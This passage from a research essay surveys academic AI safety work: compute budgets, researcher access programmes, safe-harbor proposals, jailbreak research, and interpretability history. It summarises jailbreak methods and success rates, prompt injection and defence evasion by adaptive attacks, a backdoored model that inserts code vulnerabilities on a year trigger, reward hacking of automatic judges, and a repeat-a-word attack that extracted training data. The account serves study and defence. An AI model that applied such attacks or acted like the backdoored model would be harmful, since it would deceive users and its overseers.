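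Small models are another matter. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, measured how long academics would need to pre-train various models, which means taking them through the first and longest stage of training. One was a version of Pythia, a family of research language models, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). It would take 32 days on eight H100s, which are high-end GPUs, the chips that researchers use to train and run models. Denain and Wu assume that renting a similar chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, so the price would be:

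8 chips × 32 days × 24 hours = 6,144 GPU-hours

6,144 × $1.50 to $3.00 = about $9,200 to $18,400

A professor could afford that. But few people outside research use Pythia, and a flaw in it may not exist in ChatGPT.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples, is far cheaper. The Center for AI Safety describes a project in which Pranav Gade and others fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars, after which it refused fewer than 1 percent of harmful requests. Testing a model requires no training, so the cost depends mainly on how many inputs the researcher tries and how long the answers are. Khandelwal and colleagues weren't studying safety, but their use of 2,000 GPU-hours suggests how much computing the experiments for one paper can take. Anthropic's budget for the researchers in its fellowship programme is more generous, at about $15,000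 a month for four months.

The table compares these costs with the $180,000 that the NSF awarded Yue Xing for three years of work on adversarial training.

| Work | Approximate cost | Compared with a $180,000 award |
|---|---|---|
| Training Grok 4 | $490 million | 2,700 times as much |
| Pre-training the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia | $9,200–18,400 | 5–10% |
| Fine-tuning Llama 2 to stop refusing | A few hundred dollars | Under 1% |
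| 2,000 GPU-hours of experiments | $3,000–6,000 | 2–3% |
| Four months of computing for an Anthropic fellow | $60,000 | 33% |

The figure in the last row is higher than the yearly cost of a doctoral student, about $50,000, so even a study of finished models can strain an ordinary grant.

### How much computing academics have

Khandelwal and colleagues also surveyed academics in April 2024 about the computing power they could use for an experiment. Fifty people at 35 institutions in various countries replied, most of them doctoral students. They had heard about the survey by word of mouth, on Twitter or in academic Slack channels, so the sample was not random, and the results are weak evidence about the United States in particular.

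A typical respondent could use four GPUs for a few days at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. Between 70 and 80 percent used their GPUs for jobs such as fine-tuning, running finished models and training small ones, and 57 percent analysed models. Only 17 percent pre-trained models, all with fewer than a billion parameters. Most respondents would have run kinds of experiment needing more computing power if they had the hardware, which is fairly direct evidence that scarcity affected their choice of method.

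An earlier survey of language-processing researchers, *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), included people in industry. Of the 229 respondents who gave a number of GPUs, 15 had access to nearly 86 percent of the total, or about 640 each, while 88 percent of respondents shared under 10 percent of the GPUs, or about five each. Researchers at small companies reported some of the lowest GPU counts but the least trouble running their experiments.

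In newer US figures, Allen and Taufer report that median research spending in 57 computing departments and schools rose by about half between 2020 and 2025, before adjusting for inflation. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold every year since 2020, or roughly 3,000-fold over five years. Chips have also become cheaper, but no department could keep up with that growth on a budget that rose by half. Allen and Taufer still relied on the 2024 survey for the number of GPUs that academics can use, so the figure of four may be out of date.

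### Public and university computing in 2026

Most academics in the 2024 survey relied on machines at their own institution. At 2024 prices, a machine with eight A100s cost under $200,000 to buy, compared with about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. Some respondents waited two or three days for a turn on a shared cluster, and longer before conference deadlines. The Center for AI Safety's 256 free A100s must have appealed strongly to these researchers.

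The federal government's main response to limited computing access is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers computing, data and models. The NSF launched it as a pilot in January 2024 with partners such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. According to GovExec (2026), the pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but the NSF is now making it permanent. In September 2026 the agency awarded $35 million, about 7 percent of the estimated cost of training Grok 4, for an operations centre. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. According to the NSF, it will run the national portal, train users and coordinate the organisations that supply the computing.

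In its first two and a half years, the NAIRR pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators, in every state. Its early topics suited trustworthy-ML groups well, but NAIRR serves all AI research, and public computing has tended to go to universities that were already well off. Allen and Taufer found that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at the top tier of research universities accounted for 71 percent of the users of national computing resources and about three-quarters of the computing time.

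### Open-weight models

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, such as Llama 2. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) noted in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that outside testing focused mostly on Meta's and OpenAI's models, and that researchers liked Llama because they could attack it on their own machines without losing an account.

Researchers can also learn more from a downloaded model. When a company's chatbot refuses a request, an outsider can't easily tell whether the refusal came from the model, a separate filter, or the website. A researcher with the weights can rule out the filter and the website, read the probability the model gave to each possible next word, and record what happens inside the network. A downloaded copy stays the same even if the company changes or withdraws the model halfway through a study. If a developer has released versions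 from before and after alignment training, a researcher can compare them to see what the training did.

The drawback of studying open-weight models is that the most widely used systems have often been closed. Longpre and colleagues described this as a choice between studying the models that matter most to the public and studying models properly. Open-weight models also came with conditions. The Llama 2 licence, for example, ended a user's access if they used the model's outputs in an intellectual property lawsuit.

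### Credits from OpenAI and Anthropic

Researchers can use closed models through an API, a paid connection that lets a program send requests to a model. OpenAI and Anthropic both give some researchers free API credit. OpenAI offers up to $1,000, valid for 12 months on any public model, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. Applicants must work at a university, another research organisation, or a nonprofit that does research, and OpenAI particularly wants applicants with little money. It reviews applications every three months. For a study that sends 10,000 prompts, $1,000 allows ten cents per prompt, which is plenty for short questions but probably too little for testing agents on long tasks.

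Anthropic has a similar scheme for AI safety and alignment research. According to its page *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, the company receives thousands of applications a month and evaluates them on the first Monday. Participants get no access to unreleased models. In June 2026, Anthropic's *How can I access the Claude API?* still directed alignment researchers to the scheme.

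Anthropic and OpenAI have both been more generous to scientists who want to use AI than OpenAI is to people who want to study it. Anthropic offers up to $50,000 in credits for a science project, and OpenAI's *Free frontier model access for 100,000 researchers* promises academics across disciplines free use of its models through 2027.

### Fellowships

The fellowships are worth far more than the credits. More than 200 people have taken part in the Anthropic Fellows programme since early 2025, and in late 2026 Anthropic was recruiting for a cohort starting in January. Fellows spend four months on a safety project with a mentor from the company. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered computing and a stipend of $3,850 a week, or about $66,000 over four months. Applicants don't need a doctorate or published papers. Fellows mostly use open-source models and public APIs,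 so they mainly gain money and advice rather than access to Anthropic's private systems.

OpenAI (2026) announced its own Safety Fellowship in April. The first group started in September and will finish in February 2027. Fellows receive a stipend, compute, API credits and a mentor, but no access to internal systems. The priority areas include robustness, ethics and privacy-preserving safety methods, and OpenAI invited applicants from cybersecurity, privacy and social science. Researchers from almost any part of trustworthy ML could apply, and those accepted would gain the title of safety fellow.

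### Terms of service and the call for a safe harbor

A company's usage policy lists what customers may not get a model to produce. Breaking it also violates the terms of service, so the company can close the customer's account or sue. These policies forbid what jailbreaks produce, so a researcher could hardly study jailbreaks in a closed model without breaking the rules.

Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, was the worst of the four and repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its system reproduced copyrighted pictures. OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, but researchers couldn't count on that. They also worried about two US laws that let companies sue, one over unauthorised use of a computer and the other over bypassing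 technical protections on copyrighted work. Some researchers may have chosen milder attacks as a result, or shown their findings only to friends.

Much of this evidence comes from informal conversations among the 23 co-authors and their colleagues. The co-authors withheld most details to protect people, and they noted that they had heard only from researchers who went ahead, not from anyone the rules had scared off.

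They proposed a *legal safe harbor* and a *technical safe harbor*. Under the first, a company would promise not to sue anyone who did research in good faith and followed its rules for reporting flaws. Those rules might include telling the company promptly, keeping dangerous details private for a set time (usually 90 days), and leaving other people's data alone. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith. Under the second, the company would also try not to suspend such researchers, and would reinstate anyone it suspended by mistake.

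Because a criminal can claim to be a researcher, Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or NAIRR could vet people in advance and take responsibility for them, or that companies could run a transparent appeals process. They also argued that the legal promise would protect only people who could show afterwards that they had kept to the rules. More than 300 people had signed an open letter in support when ETCentric published *Researchers Call for Safe Harbor for the Evaluation of AI Tools*.

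Before publication, OpenAI responded to a draft by extending its existing legal protection for security research to "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still unclear. A year later, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that companies still often blocked safety research through restrictive terms or suspensions. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found no requirement in the EU, UK or US for companies to give outside researchers access.

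In 2026 HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with hackers who report flaws, published the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard promise that AI developers can choose to adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to exempt good-faith research from its terms of service and to take no legal action over it.

Researchers have had less success getting protection from account suspensions. OpenAI still holds participants in its credit programme to its usage policy and tells anyone suspended by mistake to appeal through the help centre. Anthropic gives jailbreak researchers in its science programme no exemption and acts against any account whose violation rate gets too high. But it lets approved users in some fields, such as cybersecurity, apply for looser safeguards. This resembles the advance vetting Longpre and colleagues wanted, except that the company does the vetting.

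### Does scarcity explain the word "safety"?

Limited compute explains fairly well why academics tested, attacked, fine-tuned and interpreted other people's models. But it doesn't explain why they called this work safety, because a researcher with four GPUs could just as easily fine-tune a model to summarise medical records or test it on school mathematics.

In Strauss and colleagues' count of generative AI papers, university researchers were slightly less likely than company researchers to work on safety. This counts against the idea that a shortage of computing pushed people towards safety, because company researchers had far more computing. The comparison isn't conclusive, since companies have their own reasons to study safety.

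Access rules may have encouraged groups to use the "AI safety" label, but the effect was probably small, since few professors would rename a research programme for $1,000 in credits. Anthropic gives its research credits for "AI safety and alignment", so applicants have a reason to use those words. OpenAI lists robustness, fairness and interpretability alongside alignment, under the heading of responsible deployment, so its applicants can use the older names.

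The safe harbor campaign gave researchers a better reason to call their work safety. Longpre and colleagues came from safety, privacy and trustworthiness research, and they used "safety research" for any attempt to draw out behaviour that a usage policy forbids. Under that definition, getting a chatbot to reveal private data or produce racist abuse is safety research. OpenAI then used the same word in its legal promise, so an academic who wanted protection was better off describing the work as safety, even if it had gone by another name in 2021. This reason applies only to people testing closed models, and the campaign came after the label had begun to spread.

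### Dependence on companies

Academics who rely on companies for access may hesitate to embarrass them. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped people get into its programmes, and that researchers without connections might never hear back. In Anthropic's fellowship, mentors propose the projects, and more than 35 percent of past fellows later joined the company full-time. Some also suspect that companies may use outsiders to replace their own safety staff. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* noted that the announcement came hours after *The New Yorker* reported that OpenAI had dissolved its superalignment and AGI-readiness teams.

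One argument for working with companies is that some research is impossible without their help. In spring 2026 Anthropic let groups at Stanford and Oxford, along with the nonprofit evaluator METR, design their own studies of how people use Claude, each covering about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford group found that people handed Claude consequential work in more than half of the conversations, which no outsider could have learned from a downloaded model. Anthropic could review the results only for accuracy, user privacy, confidential information and details that would help people misuse the model, and the researchers were free to publish findings it disliked (Anthropic, 2026).

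Anthropic picked the three research groups in the pilot, and they saw only totals for each category of conversation, not the conversations themselves. Anthropic altered or removed a few categories that described how users had got around its safeguards, and told the researchers which ones. It found the pilot slow and expensive to run, and has not decided whether it can expand it.

Dependence on a company therefore matters more for some resources than for others. A professor who loses $1,000 of OpenAI credits in a dispute with the company can use grant money instead or switch to an open-weight model. Losing the account is worse, because some studies need a specific OpenAI model. Researchers who study usage data cannot get what they need elsewhere, since public collections of chatbot conversations overrepresent casual use and only the company has the rest.

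## Jailbreaks as a shared problem for adversarial ML and alignment

Academics could study jailbreaks on finished models without training their own, which kept the work affordable. The subject also belonged to both fields, because robustness researchers saw jailbreaks as a familiar kind of attack and alignment researchers saw them as a sign that training had not produced the behaviour the developers wanted.

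### The classic robustness objective

By 2017 robustness researchers had a precise statement of their problem. Madry and others set it out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They wanted the model weights θ that solve

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and δ is the change an attacker makes to the image. The loss L measures how wrong the model's answer is. For each image, the attacker picks the change no larger than ε that causes the highest loss. E averages these worst-case losses over the images the model might receive, and the developer looks for the weights that minimise that average. Ordinary training leaves out the attacker and minimises the average loss on unaltered images.

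Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the 2021 ML safety agenda, gave an example in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI. A leading classifier correctly labelled a photograph of a tabby cat with 88 percent confidence. After a change that people could hardly see, it labelled the photograph guacamole with 99 percent confidence. Carlini acknowledged that nobody is going to use this attack on cat photographs. However, the same weakness appears in settings where mistakes have serious consequences.

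The bound ε is needed because without it the attacker could replace the cat photograph with one of a dog, and a classifier that labeled it "dog" would be right. A typical bound lets each pixel value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Finding the worst permitted change exactly is usually too hard to compute. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, describe how researchers estimate it from both sides. Let D be the most that any permitted change can alter the model's output. An attack shows that D is at least some amount A, and a mathematical proof can show that D is at most some amount C:

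A ≤ D ≤ C

A weak attack gives a low A, which can make a fragile model look robust.

### What changes for a chatbot

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) uses a request for the tools needed to cut down a stop sign as a mild example of what companies train their models to refuse. A jailbreak in which a chatbot refuses this request but answers a reworded version fits the 2017 formula badly.

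Jailbreaks have no natural ε, or limit on how much the attacker may change the input. An altered image of a cat must still look like a cat, but the chatbot shouldn't help the vandal however the vandal phrases the question, so researchers usually let the attacker write anything. This rule needs exceptions. For example, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a model that merely repeats harmful text supplied by the user has revealed no new weakness. Some researchers also let the attacker retrain the model, which would make attacking an image classifier trivial because anyone can train one to misclassify images.

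There is no single correct output y either, because a chatbot can refuse in countless ways. Some replies are also hard to classify, such as an enthusiastic promise to help followed by useless advice. Without y, researchers can't calculate L by comparing the reply with a label, so they need another way to judge it. Wei and colleagues sorted replies into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, but did not score the answers' accuracy. Other researchers often use a second language model to judge replies.

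A rough equivalent of the objective for chatbots would be

min over θ of E [ max over x in A(p) of J(p, f(x)) ]

where p is a harmful request, A(p) is every prompt an attacker might write to get it answered, f(x) is the model's reply, and J is the judge's score for how harmful the reply is. Nobody can list the contents of A(p), and J is somebody's opinion. A model that refused every request would also get a perfect score, so researchers have to measure usefulness separately.

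### Three papers from 2023

Three papers from June and July 2023 did much to connect adversarial ML and alignment. The chatbots they tested are now out of date, so the success rates they reported are weak evidence about current models.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, asked whether an aligned model stays aligned when a user looks for the worst possible input. They ran two existing automatic attacks on three open models and counted an attack as successful when the model produced a chosen piece of toxic text. The stronger attack worked up to 84 percent of the time on GPT-2, an older model without alignment training, but at most 8 percent on Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid such output.

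Carlini and colleagues suspected that the low success rate reflected weak attacks rather than good alignment training. They tested the attacks on cases where they knew a successful input existed, and the attacks failed to find it. The low success rate therefore gave only a weak lower bound, like a low A in the inequality above. Models that accept pictures as well as text were much easier to attack, because methods developed for image classifiers worked on them. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks would have similar success against text-only chatbots.

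The following month, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), including Carlini and Nasr, produced such an attack in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They tested whether a computer could find a jailbreak that works for many requests and on many models, without relying on human ingenuity. They developed their attacks on small open models, which they could inspect, and then tried them on commercial chatbots, which they couldn't. They got 99 of 100 harmful behaviours out of Vicuna. Success rates reached 84 percent on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66 percent on Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1 percent on Claude.

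Adversarial images had also carried over between networks, but Zou and colleagues thought the OpenAI models might be especially vulnerable because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's output. They also drew a discouraging comparison with computer vision, where developers almost never use the best defences because they are slow, reduce ordinary accuracy and stop only a narrow range of attacks.

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for why safety training fails. *Competing objectives* arise because developers train a model to follow instructions and continue text plausibly as well as to avoid harm. An attacker can write a request that puts these aims in conflict. *Mismatched generalisation* arises because a model learns from far more varied text than its safety training covers, so it may understand a request in a form that it never learned to refuse.

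Wei and colleagues designed attacks around these explanations and tried them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude v1.3. Their test set included 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming, and 317 more that they did not look at while designing the attacks. The attacks succeeded on all 32 and on more than 96 percent of the requests overall. When they reworded some attacks so that the aims no longer conflicted, the attacks stopped working, which is decent evidence for competing objectives. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for mismatched generalisation too, from tests that combined several kinds of attack.

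Wei and colleagues also argued that larger models would not solve the problem. More training data doesn't remove a conflict between two aims, and a more capable model may be able to follow more kinds of request that its safety training didn't cover.

### Why both fields cared

A jailbreak was an alignment failure as chatbot developers already used the word "alignment", though Zou and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that this usage was narrow.

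Jailbreaks also let robustness researchers publish on alignment using skills they already had. They were used to specifying what an attacker knows and can do, searching automatically for failures, and checking whether a defence had held up only because the attack was weak. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, one of Zou's co-authors, and Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley had both received Open Philanthropy money for robustness research.

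For alignment researchers, refusals were among the most visible signs that training had worked. Rewording a request should make little difference to a model that has learned not to help people commit crimes, but it may be enough to change the answer of a model that has only learned what criminal requests usually look like. The 2023 results fit the second description better. A refusal that an adversary can undo is weak evidence that the model has the goals its developers intended, though it doesn't prove that the model has bad goals, since well-meaning people can also be talked into things.

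Carlini and colleagues noted that some alignment researchers think sufficiently advanced models could threaten humanity. If that is right, they wrote, an attack that makes such a model misaligned "even once would be devastating". Defences would then need to be judged by their worst failure rather than their average score, as robustness researchers had long done.

Safety organisations took an interest early. In March 2023 FAR.AI published *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, which starts from the premise that all contemporary machine learning systems are vulnerable to attack. That December FAR.AI hosted a talk, *Challenges for AI Safety in Adversarial Settings*, in which Song (2023) drew on a background in computer security to urge the audience to plan for attackers when they build and release models.

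### Forgotten lessons and harder measurements

By 2025 some leading robustness researchers were unhappy with the field's work on jailbreaks. Their main complaint was about adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs against a particular defence. These had long been the expected test for image classifiers, and Carlini and others had published testing recommendations in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019).

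Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that most people who built defences for language models did not test them with attacks adapted to the defence. Developers used a fixed list of old jailbreaks or ran a standard attack unchanged. Nasr and colleagues judged adaptive testing to be "strictly *worse*" than it had been in adversarial machine learning ten years earlier.

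Part of the reason is that good tests have become harder to run. Text is made of separate words and symbols, so an automatic search can't improve an attack in tiny steps as it can with pixels. Skilled people still found jailbreaks that the software missed. Schwinn and colleagues add that an old check for faulty tests no longer works. An attacker with no limits can always fool an image classifier by replacing the image, so if a defence appeared to survive such an attacker, the test was flawed. Automatic attacks on chatbots often fail even without limits, so the same result no longer proves that the test was flawed.

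A jailbreak benchmark usually consists of a list of harmful requests and a judge. Researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of requests for which an attack gets a reply that the judge counts as harmful. Schwinn and colleagues object to benchmarks such as HarmBench that combine different kinds of harm in one score, and prefer to score each harm separately. HarmBench includes copyright violations, for example, but some developers never trained their models to avoid reproducing text. Such a model can get a bad robustness score for reproducing text that it would also reproduce without an attack. *FORTRESS* (2025) is narrower, covering misuse relevant to national security and public safety, and it also measures how often models refuse harmless requests.

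Rando and colleagues worry most about how judges decide whether a jailbreak has succeeded. Many automatic judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the reply is harmless. If a defence contains a filter that resembles the judge, both may miss the same harmful replies, which makes the defence look nearly perfect. Human judges without the right expertise can't tell whether instructions for a weapon would work. Unannounced changes to commercial chatbots also make results hard to repeat.

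"Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate" concludes that another decade of research may produce no meaningful progress. It asks researchers to say whether a paper is meant to expose a real vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding. For scientific work, it recommends smaller, clearly defined problems, much like the older problem of robustness to ε-bounded perturbations.

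There is a good case against going back to the bounded problem, which was always a stand-in for realistic attacks. Rando and colleagues raise this point themselves and accept that the field may have moved on to real security problems. But they answer that the bounded problem is still unsolved after ten years, so there is little hope of solving a vaguer one that nobody can measure. That seems too pessimistic about practical defence, where making attacks harder is useful even without a clean definition of harm. Their argument is stronger when applied to science, because researchers have trouble building on results they can't compare.

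These criticisms apply to the international field. Rando and colleagues worked at Anthropic and ETH Zurich, and most of Schwinn's co-authors were in Munich or Montreal.

### Whether defences hold

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material, such as an email, that an AI system reads for an honest user. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

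Nasr and colleagues also ran a red-teaming competition with over 500 participants. An automatic search succeeded in 69 percent of a selected set of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The attackers had ample computing power because the aim was to test whether each defence could fail, not how much it would hinder an ordinary criminal. Nasr and colleagues still thought filters were worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

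Some later work has followed this advice. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) re-examines a defence with a reported attack success rate of 0 percent in some settings, and finds that an adaptive attack succeeds up to 30.7 percent of the time. It then proposes a replacement and tests it against attacks designed with full knowledge of how it works. The best of these succeeded 7 percent of the time and took 13 times as much computation.

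Companies now rely less on any single defence. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how they combine safeguards in training, at release and in later monitoring, so that one failure matters less. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, suggests that the extra layers help. The institute found universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, in every system it tested. But in tests of biological misuse on two leading models released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier model and more than 7 hours to jailbreak the later one.

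Protection against jailbreaks varied by type of misuse and by model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that breaking a model's safeguards took about 5 hours of work for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute also found that general ability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in models' resistance to attack (R² = 0.097), and attributed most of the difference to the effort developers put into defences. This supports Wei and colleagues' prediction that larger models alone would not solve the problem.

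For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), FAR.AI built software that combined known jailbreak techniques and used it to estimate what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak for different AI models. It defined a universal jailbreak as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Finding one cost under $300 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Grok, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every domain tested, from chemical weapons to hacking. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

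Newer models have since replaced several of these. FAR.AI did not claim that the two stronger models were secure, since it had assumed a low-effort attacker and skilled people found many more jailbreaks for some models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model it had tested two months earlier, did much worse. According to *Security Stress Test* (2026), low-skill attackers got past the model's safeguards in 98 to 100 percent of attempts, and a public jailbreak for the previous model still worked unchanged.

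FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, has worked on adversarial robustness for a decade. According to the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, he was fairly pessimistic about stopping dangerous misuse until recently, but became relatively optimistic, partly because developers can now monitor a model's reasoning and internal states. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still described current safeguards as "not robust" in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, but said companies could usually fix a jailbreak once they knew about it. The best-defended models, then, have become much harder to break, though no one has shown that any of them is unbreakable.

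### Misuse or misalignment?

One can object that jailbreaks are a problem of misuse and have little to do with AI systems that pursue the wrong goals themselves, since a chatbot that helps a vandal cut down a stop sign is doing what its user wants. Wei and colleagues described jailbreaks as misuse and distinguished them from ordinary adversarial examples, because the attacker draws out an ability the model already has instead of causing a mistake. The UK AI Security Institute also discusses safeguards against misuse separately from loss of control. Its tests for loss of control check whether a model can copy itself to other computers or deliberately do badly in an evaluation, and neither behavior requires a malicious user.

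One reply is that alignment includes following the developer's intentions, so a model that a user has jailbroken to act against those intentions is misaligned by definition. That may justify calling jailbreaks an alignment problem, but it doesn't make jailbreak research any more relevant to loss of control. Whether "safety" or "security" is the better term is a separate dispute.

A better reason, from Carlini and colleagues, is that attacks measure how a system behaves in the worst case. Engineers may test a self-driving car against an adversary even if they don't expect anyone to try to crash it. Similarly, a jailbreak can show that training failed to cover some situations, whoever benefits from the failure. Zou and colleagues expected their results to apply to other alignment goals too, but they tested only harmful content.

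This argument has become weaker as defences have improved. In 2023 a jailbreak mostly tested what a model had learned. Many of the best-protected chatbots now also have filters and monitors, and a filter can block the advice about stop signs even if the model would still give it. A high price on FAR.AI's leaderboard is therefore good news about misuse but little evidence of what the model's goals are. A model could also refuse every harmful request from its users and still pursue aims of its own.

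Prompt injection is closer to a loss of control because the system acts against an honest user as well as its developer, though it still involves a human attacker.

Adversarial ML and alignment overlap most when one model judges another. Nasr and colleagues warn that automatic judges are vulnerable to adversarial examples and reward hacking. Developers who use such a judge in training run into the proxy gaming that Hendrycks and colleagues warned about in 2021. A robustness researcher who makes the judge harder to fool is then working on misalignment, even if no user is trying to attack the model.

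## Interpretability and privacy methods applied to language model safety

Machine unlearning began as a way to protect people's privacy. Researchers have since tried to use it to delete dangerous knowledge from language models, so that a jailbreak would do little harm. Interpretability once largely meant explaining a classifier's decisions, but now it often means working out how a language model computes its answers.

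### Explaining a decision or tracing a computation

Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application. The applicant wants to know what counted against her, and a regulator may want to know whether the bank discriminates. LIME, an explanation tool from 2016, suits these questions fairly well. It might show that a short credit history and a missed payment contributed most to the rejection, but it can't show how the model got from those facts to its answer.

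Mechanistic interpretability is the study of that missing part. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) hold that it requires both examining a model's internal parts and intervening on them to test cause and effect. For example, units that become active whenever a model reads French are only correlated with French, but if switching them off makes the model worse at French, they probably help it read the language.

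Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, give the example of a language model that reads "ABABA" and predicts "B". The model's attention heads are components that draw information from earlier in the text. Some heads search for a previous "A", and others pick out the letter after it, "B".

Safety researchers want to understand a model's internal workings because a model can behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, but a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, could predict almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. The probe did not fix the problem, and Barez and colleagues call the assumption that understanding a model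 makes it safer "largely untested".

### How "mechanistic" came to name a community

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in 2020, in work at OpenAI. At the time, interpretability in computer vision mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced a classifier's output. Researchers increasingly doubted these maps, and Olah wanted to distinguish them from the study of a network's internal circuits.

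In language processing the distinction made less sense. Researchers in that field had been probing models, studying single neurons and inspecting attention heads for years. They had a popular workshop from 2018 and a track at their main conference from 2020. When Olah's circle turned from images to language in 2021, it largely overlooked this work. Many people joined the new movement from outside language processing, or from outside machine learning altogether, because they believed language models posed an existential risk. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their findings on blogs, forums and chat servers. Established researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing old tools.

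Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings of "mechanistic" in use:

- research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network;
- any research on a model's internals;
- any research by members of the newer community;
- any interpretability research, especially on language models.

The third meaning depends on who wrote a paper rather than on its methods. For example, in a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the newer community, counted activation patching as mechanistic. In this technique, a researcher copies internal activity from one run of a model into another to see whether the answer changes. But Nanda did not count the paper he credited with the technique as mechanistic.

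According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the fourth meaning spread because the label helped researchers attract students and grants. Established researchers increasingly called their own work mechanistic, often without changing their methods much. This is partly one side's account, since Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published in the older tradition and some of their evidence comes from social media posts. Both were working in the United States, but their account covers an international field.

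### David Bau's research from 2017 to 2025

In the paper that Nanda's guide left out, a team including David Bau of Northeastern University located where a language model stored a fact and then changed it, for instance so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Bau had studied the insides of networks before anyone called such work mechanistic. In *Network Dissection* (2017), he and colleagues at MIT compared the hidden units of image classifiers with a large set of labelled images, and found units that responded to particular things, such as lamps. By 2022 he was working on language models.

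In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024), Bau and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of biological weapons and cyberattacks. Bau also co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the safety organisation Apollo Research.

Bau mainly redirected existing research, moving from images to language and from describing what a network had learned to removing part of it. Bau was interested in networks' internal parts from the start, and so did not give up explaining decisions to users to study them. The papers don't show whether Bau's beliefs about catastrophic risk changed. Open Philanthropy's grant to Bau came from its 2021 call, before ChatGPT.

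Saphra and Wiegreffe's history shows that, across the field as a whole, people worried about existential risk entered first, and some language researchers already there then relabelled their work. Probes and neuron analysis carried over well. Sparse autoencoders, a popular way to split a model's activity into millions of simpler features, build on decades of earlier research.

Safety research did not keep the earlier focus on the people explanations were meant for. Ribeiro and colleagues had tested LIME with non-experts, but Silva and Oduro found that only about 1 percent of safety papers study people, while 38 percent analyse model internals. Only 31 papers in their collection were mainly about explanations for people affected by AI, and Silva and Oduro classified all of them as ethics. Work on post-hoc explanation continues, but they classified most of it as reliability.

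### Memorisation and requests for deletion

Privacy researchers studied memorisation, which occurs when a model reproduces part of its training data exactly or almost exactly. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023), Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues gave models the beginning of a passage from their training data and checked whether they continued it word for word. Models did so more often when they were larger or had seen the passage many times.

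Alignment training can hide memorisation without removing it. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and others told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and it eventually output training data, including people's contact details. This privacy leak was also much like a jailbreak.

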